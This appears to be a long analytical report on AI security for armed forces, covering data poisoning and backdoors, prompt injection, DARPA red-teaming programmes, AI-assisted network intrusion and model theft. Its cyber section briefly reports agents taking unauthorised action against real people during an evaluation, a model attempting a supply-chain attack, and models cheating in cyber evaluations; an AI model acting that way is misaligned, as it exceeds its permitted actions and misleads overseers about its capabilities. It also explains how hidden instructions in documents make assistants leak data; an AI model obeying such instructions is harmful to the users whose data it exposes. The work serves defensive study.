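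In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data to poison it, as researchers used to assume. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. This was meant to train the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

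The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The researchers measured success with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the poisoned models went above 200.

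A backdoor that produces gibberish is relatively harmless, although a headquarters that relied on the model would be unable to use it whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the model further. They also tested two other backdoors. For the first, they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German. For the second, which was more harmful, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The success of this backdoor also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

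The study does not show that a poisoned training set would lead to a poisoned product. After the first stage of training, developers train a language model further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives this. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, by amounts that depended on how they had planted it. They also did not test the behaviour that would matter most to an armed force, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in a certain military situation. Teaching a model something so specific may take more examples.

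Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That is more than 1,000 times the share that sufficed for the largest models in the experiment, so filtering could remove most of the poisoned text and still leave enough for an attack. This matters to the Pentagon because the commercial chatbots on its networks come from developers who train on large amounts of public text.

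A truck detector trained on pictures from the force's own aircraft is harder for outsiders to poison, because they would need access to the stored video or to the people who label it. It may be easier to poison the general image-recognition model the team starts with, or a public collection of pictures it adds to its own. An attacker who plants a backdoor by any of these routes also has to get its trigger in front of the finished model, which is simple if the trigger is paint on a truck and harder if it is a phrase that has to appear in a classified prompt.

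### Removing a backdoor from an intrusion detector

Armed forces also use models to defend their networks, but good training data for this is scarce, so a military security team may use public records of network traffic that someone else has labelled. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) studies the risks of this. The researchers, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and two universities, planted a backdoor in a small intrusion detector and then removed it. They presented the work at a military communications conference, but their data came from simulated attacks on a small company's network.

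Their detector used 121 measurements of each connection to classify it as harmless or malicious. They chose a packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers the packet can pass through, as the trigger. The highest value for each connection in the original data was always between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones among them as harmless.

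The finished detector recognised 91.34% of malicious connections when the trigger was absent and 5.19% when it was present. In a second experiment, which used two measurements as the trigger, it recognised none when the trigger was present. Malicious connections were a small part of the traffic, so the trigger in the first experiment lowered overall accuracy only from 99.29% to 97.79%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might have missed the problem.

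To find the backdoor, the researchers used the fact that each neuron in this type of network either passes a signal on or outputs zero. For a single connection, the neurons that are switched off drop out, and the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs:

*h*(*x*) = Σ *βⱼxⱼ*

The term *βⱼxⱼ* is the contribution of measurement *j* to the verdict. The researchers calculated these contributions for every connection the detector had called harmless, then grouped connections with similar contributions. In one group of 3,233 connections, the verdict depended heavily on the time-to-live, which was 66 for every connection. An analyst would find this odd, since time-to-live is normally a poor indicator of whether traffic is malicious.

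They then set to zero the weights that carried the trigger from the input into the first layer of neurons. The repaired detector recognised 90.91% of malicious connections with or without the trigger, and its rate on clean traffic fell by less than half a percentage point. They did not have to retrain it or relabel any data. Repairing the backdoor with two measurements worked about as well, and the detector then recognised 90.48% of malicious connections when the trigger was present.

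Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, using the value 66, which did not occur in the original data. A simple count of the values might therefore have exposed it too, whereas a careful attacker would pick a combination that looks ordinary. The method also needs data that contains the trigger, which a team that downloads a finished model usually lacks, even though it has the least reason to trust the model. Nor can the method distinguish a backdoor from an accidental quirk of training, so an analyst has to do so. Even so, the method is useful to a force that has to train on other people's data, because an analyst can follow it and it reduces accuracy very little.

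### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model will read, and the model follows them. The attack requires neither gradients nor access to training data. It works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has looked up as a single sequence of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates the instructions from the documents.

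Suppose a supply officer asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's messages. One message comes from outside and contains an instruction to look up the unit's fuel stocks and add the figures to a web address. The assistant works with the officer's access rights, so the file server treats the search as a legitimate request. If the officer's software opens that address, the figures go to whoever runs the website. The attacker needs no account on the network because the assistant uses the officer's access. The amount that can leak depends on what the officer may read, which is why it mattered that any user of the early NGC2 prototype could open everything on it.

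In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that searches a user's emails and files. Aim demonstrated that a single email could make Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

An air gap would stop data from leaving the network this way, but a hidden instruction could still distort a summary or a plan, or move secrets to a part of the network where a spy can read them. The instruction could arrive in any intercepted or captured document that an analyst asks the assistant to translate.

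*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer models may resist better, but a low failure rate against last year's attacks is little evidence of how they would hold up against an intelligence service that can keep trying.

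Limiting what the assistant can do once it has read something hostile seems more promising. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans its steps from the user's request alone, so text in a document cannot add new ones. The system also checks where each piece of data may go. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That drop seems acceptable for an assistant that handles secrets. However, a hostile document can still put false statements into a summary.

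### What DARPA's programmes have found

DARPA set up its first large programme on these attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), because defences at the time worked only against particular attacks. A detector trained to withstand one kind of patch might still fail against another. GARD looked for defences against broad classes of attack and more realistic ways to test them.

In March 2024 a DARPA official said the agency had passed defences from its GARD programme to the Pentagon's data and AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists four products available to other researchers: a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox, benchmark data and training materials. These help engineers find out how easily someone can fool a model, but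 they are some way from a general defence.

DARPA's next programme suggests that GARD did not settle the main military question of how far these attacks threaten battlefield systems. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) page states that nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could field within one to three years. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* (2025) describes a toolkit that combines physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare.

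Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who runs SABER, thinks earlier research focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says an enemy could also attack the system's surroundings, its sensors, its data links and the way it calls the model. For instance, a red team might jam one sensor so that a vehicle depends on another that the team already knows how to fool, which a test of the detector alone would not reveal.

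The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for exercises with ground vehicles, nine for exercises with drones and the rest for writing up the lessons. Contractors joined only recently. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. No results from SABER appear to be public yet. Some may stay secret because an enemy could use a list of tricks that work on American vehicles.

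### Jamming, decoys and camouflage

An enemy who wants to stop a drone has simpler options than these attacks. Jamming can cut its radio link or satellite navigation. A net can hide a truck from both the detector and the operator, and an inflatable decoy can draw an expensive missile. None of these methods requires the model's weights, and a software update does not undo them. An adversarial patch takes specialists to design, may fail in bad light and protects only against models similar to the one it was designed against.

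The Pentagon and its allies also take older methods of attack on AI systems seriously. Cooper (2024) reported in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* that Australian scientists simulated electronic, electro-optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles in South Australia in late 2023. The announcement gives no success rates, so it does not show how well the vehicles coped.

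The objection is convincing at present for hiding vehicles from drones. It may weaken as drones become more autonomous, because jamming the radio link does not stop a drone that can find its target without one, so the enemy has to deceive its sensors instead. Knowledge of the model could also improve the cheap methods. For example, someone with a copy of a detector could test several ways of draping a net over a vehicle and use the one that lowers the detection score most.

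In 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine, satellite pictures showed that Russia had laid car tyres on the wings of bombers parked at its air bases. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the plane. If this was the purpose, Russia was attacking a model through its input, though probably without calculating which arrangement of tyres would fool it. There is no public evidence that the tyres saved an aircraft.

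The objection applies much less to poisoning and prompt injection. Camouflage cannot get a chatbot to reveal a headquarters' files, and jamming will not make an intrusion detector ignore a particular intruder. Jamming is also easy to notice, while a backdoor can stay hidden until an attacker needs it.

No publicly documented case shows an armed force using a computed adversarial patch, a poisoned training set or a prompt injection in combat. Attacks on civilian systems are better recorded. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that collected 89 real-world attack scenarios against machine learning and another that counted 500 attacks, but neither is a count of attacks on armed forces. The lack of combat cases is fairly good evidence that adversarial patches are rare, because soldiers would photograph them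 and capture some. It is weaker evidence that poisoning is rare, because an operator whose detector misses a truck can't tell whether the cause was a backdoor or an ordinary mistake.

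## AI-assisted hacking of military networks

Like the Army's reviewers, a spy who obtained one of the unreviewed applications on the Army's early NGC2 prototype would have had to work out which of its many possible flaws an attacker could use. That takes skilled people, and even a large intelligence service has a limited number of them. Language models can now do part of this work, along with many other steps in a break-in, so a network can become easier to attack even if nothing on it changes.

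### From the first machine to the database

Suppose a spy wants a headquarters' supply records and has already got onto its network, perhaps with a contractor's stolen password. The spy starts with reconnaissance, listing the machines and the software they run. The spy then uses a flaw in one of those programs to run commands on its machine, a step called exploitation. The spy searches that machine for passwords, uses them to log in to another and searches again, which security specialists call lateral movement. If an unfamiliar program blocks the spy's progress, the spy may have to reverse-engineer it (work out how it operates without its source code). Finally, the spy copies the records out of the network. A careful spy also sets up a second way in and tries not to trigger alarms.

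The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how much of a cyberattack a model can complete. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine groups, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines and the model starts without any passwords. A program passes the model's commands to ordinary hacking tools and returns the results, and the model then chooses its next command. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

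Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference between 3 and 6 complete runs.

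The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower involves operational technology, meaning computers that control physical machinery. The earlier version had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers.

AISI also times people on shorter hacking tasks. In February it estimated that the length of task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but the estimate for the newest models is rough because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

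### What the simulations leave out

AISI connected the models to the network, so they did not have to get past its outer defences. Nobody was watching for intruders, the usual defensive tools were missing, and the models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

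The missing defenders matter a great deal because a model can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Now suppose that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out for good. The chance *P* that the attacker ever succeeds is

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*, so *P* = *s* / [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]

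With *d* = 0.5, *P* falls to 46%, regardless of how many attempts the attacker had planned. These values are illustrative, and a real defender would also interrupt some attempts that would otherwise have worked.

Later tests suggest that models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. The security company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI makes a stronger claim, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It says that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across several well-protected systems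 without a person directing each step. The two accounts may differ because "well-protected" and "fully hardened" describe different targets.

AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its simulations, but no post on its *Blog* up to late October announces a result from a simulation with them. In July it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do.

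An enemy may not need the best model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so an intelligence service can run such a model on its own servers, where the developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off. In July AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones. With that lag, an open-weight model would match the first Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but it may take longer because Mythos was an unusually large jump.

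Some evidence also comes from attacks on real targets. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state group. The hackers had tricked its AI model Claude into treating the work as an authorised security test. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the theft of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported.

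### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told an open Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The claim supported Warner's argument that the government should require tests of advanced models before their release.

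The Economist then quoted Warner in an article by Shashank Joshi. Social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", but the NSA had not confirmed one. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces the story to an internal test and prints Joshi's correction. "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think," he wrote, adding that he should have included caveats. He supposed that the testers had used Mythos with other tools under "very particular conditions". That sounds likely, but it was his own reading of the claim, and he did not say he had seen the test results.

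The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, published on 23 June, gives the most specific account. An unnamed US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together. According to the official, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The official did not confirm that Mythos reached "almost all" classified systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

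Much else is unknown, including which systems the agencies tested, how much access they gave Mythos, how much people helped it and whether anyone has fixed the flaws. Access is especially important because an air gap would normally keep an outside model off a classified network, so the testers presumably connected Mythos to the systems or gave it copies of the software. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* describes the systems as the NSA's own, but "our classified systems" could mean the whole government's.

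The GAO's human testers also got into a weapon system in an hour, so even if Warner's version is right, speed alone would not show that Mythos did something people cannot. Finding flaws in many systems at once would be a bigger change, because human teams have to work through them a few at a time.

### The same models in the hands of defenders

Defenders can use these models to find and fix flaws in their own software. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in 2025, asked teams to build systems that find flaws, exploit them and write patches without human help. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA says the competition showed that AI agents can in some cases find and fix real flaws in open-source software faster than human teams. Open-source software is a favourable case because anyone can read the code and propose a fix, whereas an armed force that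 bought a radar may not have its source code or the right to change it.

In a test closer to the military problem, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of AISI's own cloud platform for mistakes in its settings. AISI reported in July that they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. After the Cloud One breach, an air force might want the same search done on its control plane. But AISI's staff had advantages over an intruder, since they could search openly and fix the flaws they found.

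US Cyber Command and the NSA are preparing to use commercial models on their most secret networks. Three people told Politico that Rudd had announced a joint task force in an internal email, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The task force will assess how the agencies can run such models safely. A Cyber Command officer will lead it, with technical help mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the effort necessary because defenders need AI to detect intruders and decide which flaws to fix first.

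An agent that searches a secret network for flaws needs broad access, and its findings would be very useful to a spy. The agent may also go beyond its orders. Posts on AISI's *Blog* describe an incident during a routine cyber evaluation in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. They also examine why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others install. The task force would therefore need to restrict and log its own agents as strictly as it does outside contractors.

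President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is meant to let the government examine powerful AI models before their public release. Military Times reported that it sets up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", through which companies can voluntarily let the Pentagon scan their systems for software vulnerabilities before release. The Associated Press described the arrangement more broadly, as a framework for vetting a model's national security risks for up to a month. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the government could also use the 30 days to find weak points in electricity grids and hospitals. For defence networks, finding weak points would be the most valuable use of that time, since the government could repair them before an enemy had the same model.

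The order recommends but does not require cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this to Warner as a good balance between innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Michael said all the companies had agreed to take part.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version with added safeguards. Anthropic then switched both off for all customers. More than 100 security specialists protested that this deprived defenders of good tools, and that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, the directive inconvenienced defenders more than it hindered foreign intelligence services, which could use another model.

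### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers need only one usable flaw, whereas defenders have to deal with all of them. Old software gives attackers more flaws to choose from. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Armed forces also run custom programs that few outsiders have examined, and until now the labour of examining them gave some protection. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that models remove this protection because they can read finished programs without the source code. The Indian Express opinion article *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* sets out his view that AI favours defenders of open-source software and attackers of proprietary software.

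Defenders can find and fix flaws in new software before anyone installs it, and one repair can protect every user. Mythos found 271 bugs in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's developers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Defenders may also get the best models first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders next.

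Some critics think both sides of this argument exaggerate what has changed. In April the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that a published test of Mythos was run with a protection that real software uses switched off. The Indian Express article adds that Mythos needed thousands of attempts to find the flaws it is best known for, and that many of them were not exploitable. It also argues that most successful attacks use flaws that defenders already know about and have not patched. This is a good reason not to panic about unknown flaws, but an armed force that patches slowly is still at risk because a model can exploit known flaws too.

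The disagreement depends largely on how long a repair takes to reach the systems in use. Let *D* be the time defenders need to find a flaw, *P* the time they then need to patch it everywhere, and *A* the time an attacker needs to find it and build a working attack. If both start together, the system is exposed for

*W* = *D* + *P* − *A*

days, or not at all if *W* is negative. Suppose that *D* is 300 days, *P* is 60 and *A* is 400. The patch arrives 40 days before the attack is ready. Now suppose that AI makes both sides ten times faster at everything except installing patches. *D* falls to 30 and *A* to 40, while *P* stays at 60, so the system is exposed for 50 days. The same improvement on both sides has helped the attacker. To remove the exposure, the defenders would have to cut the patching time to 10 days. A 30-day head start, such as the executive order might provide, would still leave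 20 days.

For a web browser that updates itself overnight, the time needed to patch a flaw, *P*, may be short enough for defenders to have the advantage. It is probably much longer for many weapons. Engineers may have to test a change to an aircraft's software before the aircraft can fly again, a contractor may control the code, and someone may have to carry the update by hand to a network with no outside connection. Publishing a patch can also help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then look for machines that still run the old one.

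There appears to be no public figure for how long the Pentagon takes to patch fielded systems. The time seems to vary widely, since the Army reported quick repairs to NGC2 while the Air Force halted updates on Cloud One.

Where fast patching is impossible, defenders can still limit what an intruder reaches. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommend dividing networks into sealed-off parts and improving detection while owners plan longer-term upgrades. Astra's flat scores on evasion suggest that detection is worth funding, at least until a model can evade detection as well as it can break in.

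## Why software is easier to steal than hardware

The claim that AI is especially easy to steal rests on the fact that a stolen program is already a finished product, while someone who steals a blueprint still has to build what it describes. Further copies of the program cost almost nothing. The owner also keeps the original and may never notice the theft, especially if the system has no logs, as was the case with the early NGC2 prototype.

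The theft of a digital hardware drawing can go unnoticed just as the theft of software can, because the owner still has the original. Software and hardware differ in what it takes to turn the stolen file into something useful. Two well-known thefts illustrate how large that difference can be.

### The F-35 data and EternalBlue

In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter's design and electronics. They had encrypted the data on its way out, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken. The contractors reportedly kept the most sensitive material on computers with no internet connection. Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) lists Chinese intrusions into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and puts the total stolen at about 50 terabytes, including designs of American stealth fighters.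 According to their shorter Washington Post article, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), the 50 terabytes also include data on radars, missiles and engines, so the F-35's share is unclear.

A criminal case shows how much work such a theft involves, even before anyone tries to build an aircraft from the stolen data. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft. The hackers needed someone who understood aircraft, and Su told them which people and companies to target and which files to take. He also translated some of the stolen documents.

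China now has a fighter, the J-35, that looks much like the F-35. In September 2025, about 16 years after the newspaper's report, China released footage of the J-35 taking off from a carrier. It is not publicly known how much the stolen data helped the J-35's designers.

Attackers reused EternalBlue within weeks of its publication. The program, reportedly written by the US National Security Agency, broke into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Another program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue in June. The American and British governments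 blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. If they were right, two foreign states had used an American cyberweapon within eleven weeks of its publication.

Not all of the gap between four weeks and 16 years comes from software being easier to copy. The Shadow Brokers gave EternalBlue to everyone at once, so four weeks is how long the fastest of many groups took. EternalBlue also needed very little else, since it ran on an ordinary PC and its targets had already installed the software it attacked. Even so, WannaCry was poorly made. It checked for an unregistered web address before it spread, and most of the spreading stopped when a security researcher registered the address.

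A stolen model is a finished program, like EternalBlue, but as with the F-35 data, using it may require equipment that the thief does not have. EternalBlue did not work on computers that had installed a patch Microsoft published a month before the leak, but nothing the owner of a stolen model installs will stop the thief's copy from running.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to copy a model out of a network depends on the number of weights *N*, the bytes per weight *b* and the speed of the connection *r*, in bits per second:

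*t* = 8*Nb* / *r*

The 8 converts bytes into bits. At one byte per weight, the truck detector takes up 25 megabytes and a language model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck detector, 25 million weights | 25 MB | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Language model, 100 billion weights | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
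| Language model, 1 trillion weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Aircraft and weapons data taken by China | 50 TB | 4.6 days | 15 months |

The column for 1 gigabit per second overstates how fast a thief could usually copy a model, because the thief would rarely have a whole fast connection to use and might slow down on purpose to avoid notice. A limit on outgoing data can therefore hinder the theft of a very large model, but it barely protects the detector, which is no bigger than a batch of holiday photographs.

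The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to its value, though. The stolen aircraft data took up as much space as 50 of the trillion-weight models, but China still had to learn how to make a jet engine.

### What a stolen model still needs

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Just holding a trillion one-byte weights takes at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and serving a headquarters full of users would take many more. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises against new controls on general-purpose AI software because they are unlikely to succeed, and describes controls on chip-making equipment as much more promising. On that view, a government may have more success denying an enemy the chips to run a large model than denying it the software.

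Sensors and targets are a bigger problem for someone who steals the detector. It was trained on images from one type of camera at certain heights, and it may do badly with a different camera on a lower-flying drone. It was also trained to find the enemy's trucks, so if China stole an American detector, it would be best at recognising Chinese vehicles, and China would have to retrain it to find American ones. The thief would also have to connect the model to the drone's controls and the operator's display, because the weights file does not include those connections.

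The stolen file also contains only the version of the model that existed when it was copied. The American team would keep correcting its detector with video of new vehicles and camouflage, while the thief would have to collect and label its own pictures. That takes people who understand the model and an organisation that can use the model's output. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because it works in supportive institutions, and that war may not offer these conditions. The thief's army would face the same difficulty as the owner's.

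All this matters much less if the thief wants to hide from the detector rather than use it. Engineers can design camouflage against it with the weights and a desktop computer, without the drone or its camera. They should still test the result outdoors.

Stolen aircraft designs can serve the same purpose. A country that cannot build an F-35 may be able to use its drawings to look for the angles from which it is most visible to radar. Stolen hardware data therefore has some value even without a factory, so the contrast with software is smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

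### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

In the winter 2018/19 issue of *International Security*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli published the most detailed case against the idea that a country can reach military equality through theft. They argue that copying is worthwhile only if the imitator can use foreign knowledge without much preparation and the knowledge is easy to transfer. Both conditions held for the great powers around 1900, but they argue that neither holds for advanced weapons now.

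They attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts might interfere with each other, and *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 45,000 for 300 parts and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and small errors can be serious. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch spoiled its low visibility to radar.

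To turn a foreign design into a working weapon, an imitator needs laboratories, test sites, machine tools and trained workers, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down. For example, when the US Navy tried to refurbish nuclear warheads, it could not reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made in the 1980s, because there were few records and almost all the experts had left. Solving the problem took about ten years and cost $69 million according to the Washington Post article, or more than $90 million according to the journal article.

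Gilli and Gilli tested the theory by comparing two attempts at imitation. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite a weak start and little access to British know-how. China had far more help with its J-20 stealth fighter, including the stolen data, foreign investment and parts of an American F-117 that crashed in Serbia. China began work on the fighter in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017, still without the engines its designers wanted. It spent about $22 billion developing engines between 2010 and 2015, and one blew up in a ground test.

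China's savings were modest too, and the J-20 was a worse aircraft than the American F-22 it resembles. Gilli and Gilli cite a price of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They call this an advantage of 14% to 20%, although their prices give 16% to 30%.

This evidence is now old, and it compares the J-20 with the best American fighter, the F-22. A J-20 that loses to an F-22 could still be very useful against other aircraft. McCabe (2026), in *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, writes that China has since deployed much more capable weapons, which it can use against the United States as well as its neighbours. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) adds that China's armed forces devote most of their technical effort to using inventions from abroad, obtained partly by theft and reverse engineering. Gilli and Gilli claimed only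 that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, and two decades of work on the J-20 fit that claim.

### Whether the argument applies to AI

Gilli and Gilli expected that countries would need heavy investment and much trial and error to build AI into their weapons. This seems right for the weapon as a whole. The Congressional Research Service likewise found that many commercial AI applications need significant changes before armed forces can use them.

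The argument is much weaker for the model itself. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Nobody can write down how to recognise a truck from above in every light and season, but the detector's weights store that ability in a file. A thief who copies the file gets the ability without having to learn it from the detector's makers, who could not have explained it.

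The same difference appears when production stops. In 2017, the US Air Force estimated that resuming production of the F-22, which had ended six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion. It would have had to restore the factory tools and rebuild the workers' experience. An AI model can still be run from a backup six years after its developers stop working on it, as long as somebody has kept compatible software and chips.

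But some software works only on the machine it was written for. The F-35 runs on about 5.6 million lines of code written for its particular wings, engine and sensors, so China could not install that code on a J-20 and expect the aircraft to fly. Similarly, a model built to steer one particular missile could not simply be installed in a different one.

Gilli and Gilli also write that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there" and has only one or a few obstacles left. This makes AI theft look more dangerous, because China now has its own AI laboratories, engineers and data centres, whereas in the late 1990s it was decades behind in fighter design. It could put a stolen model to work far sooner than it could use a stolen engine drawing.

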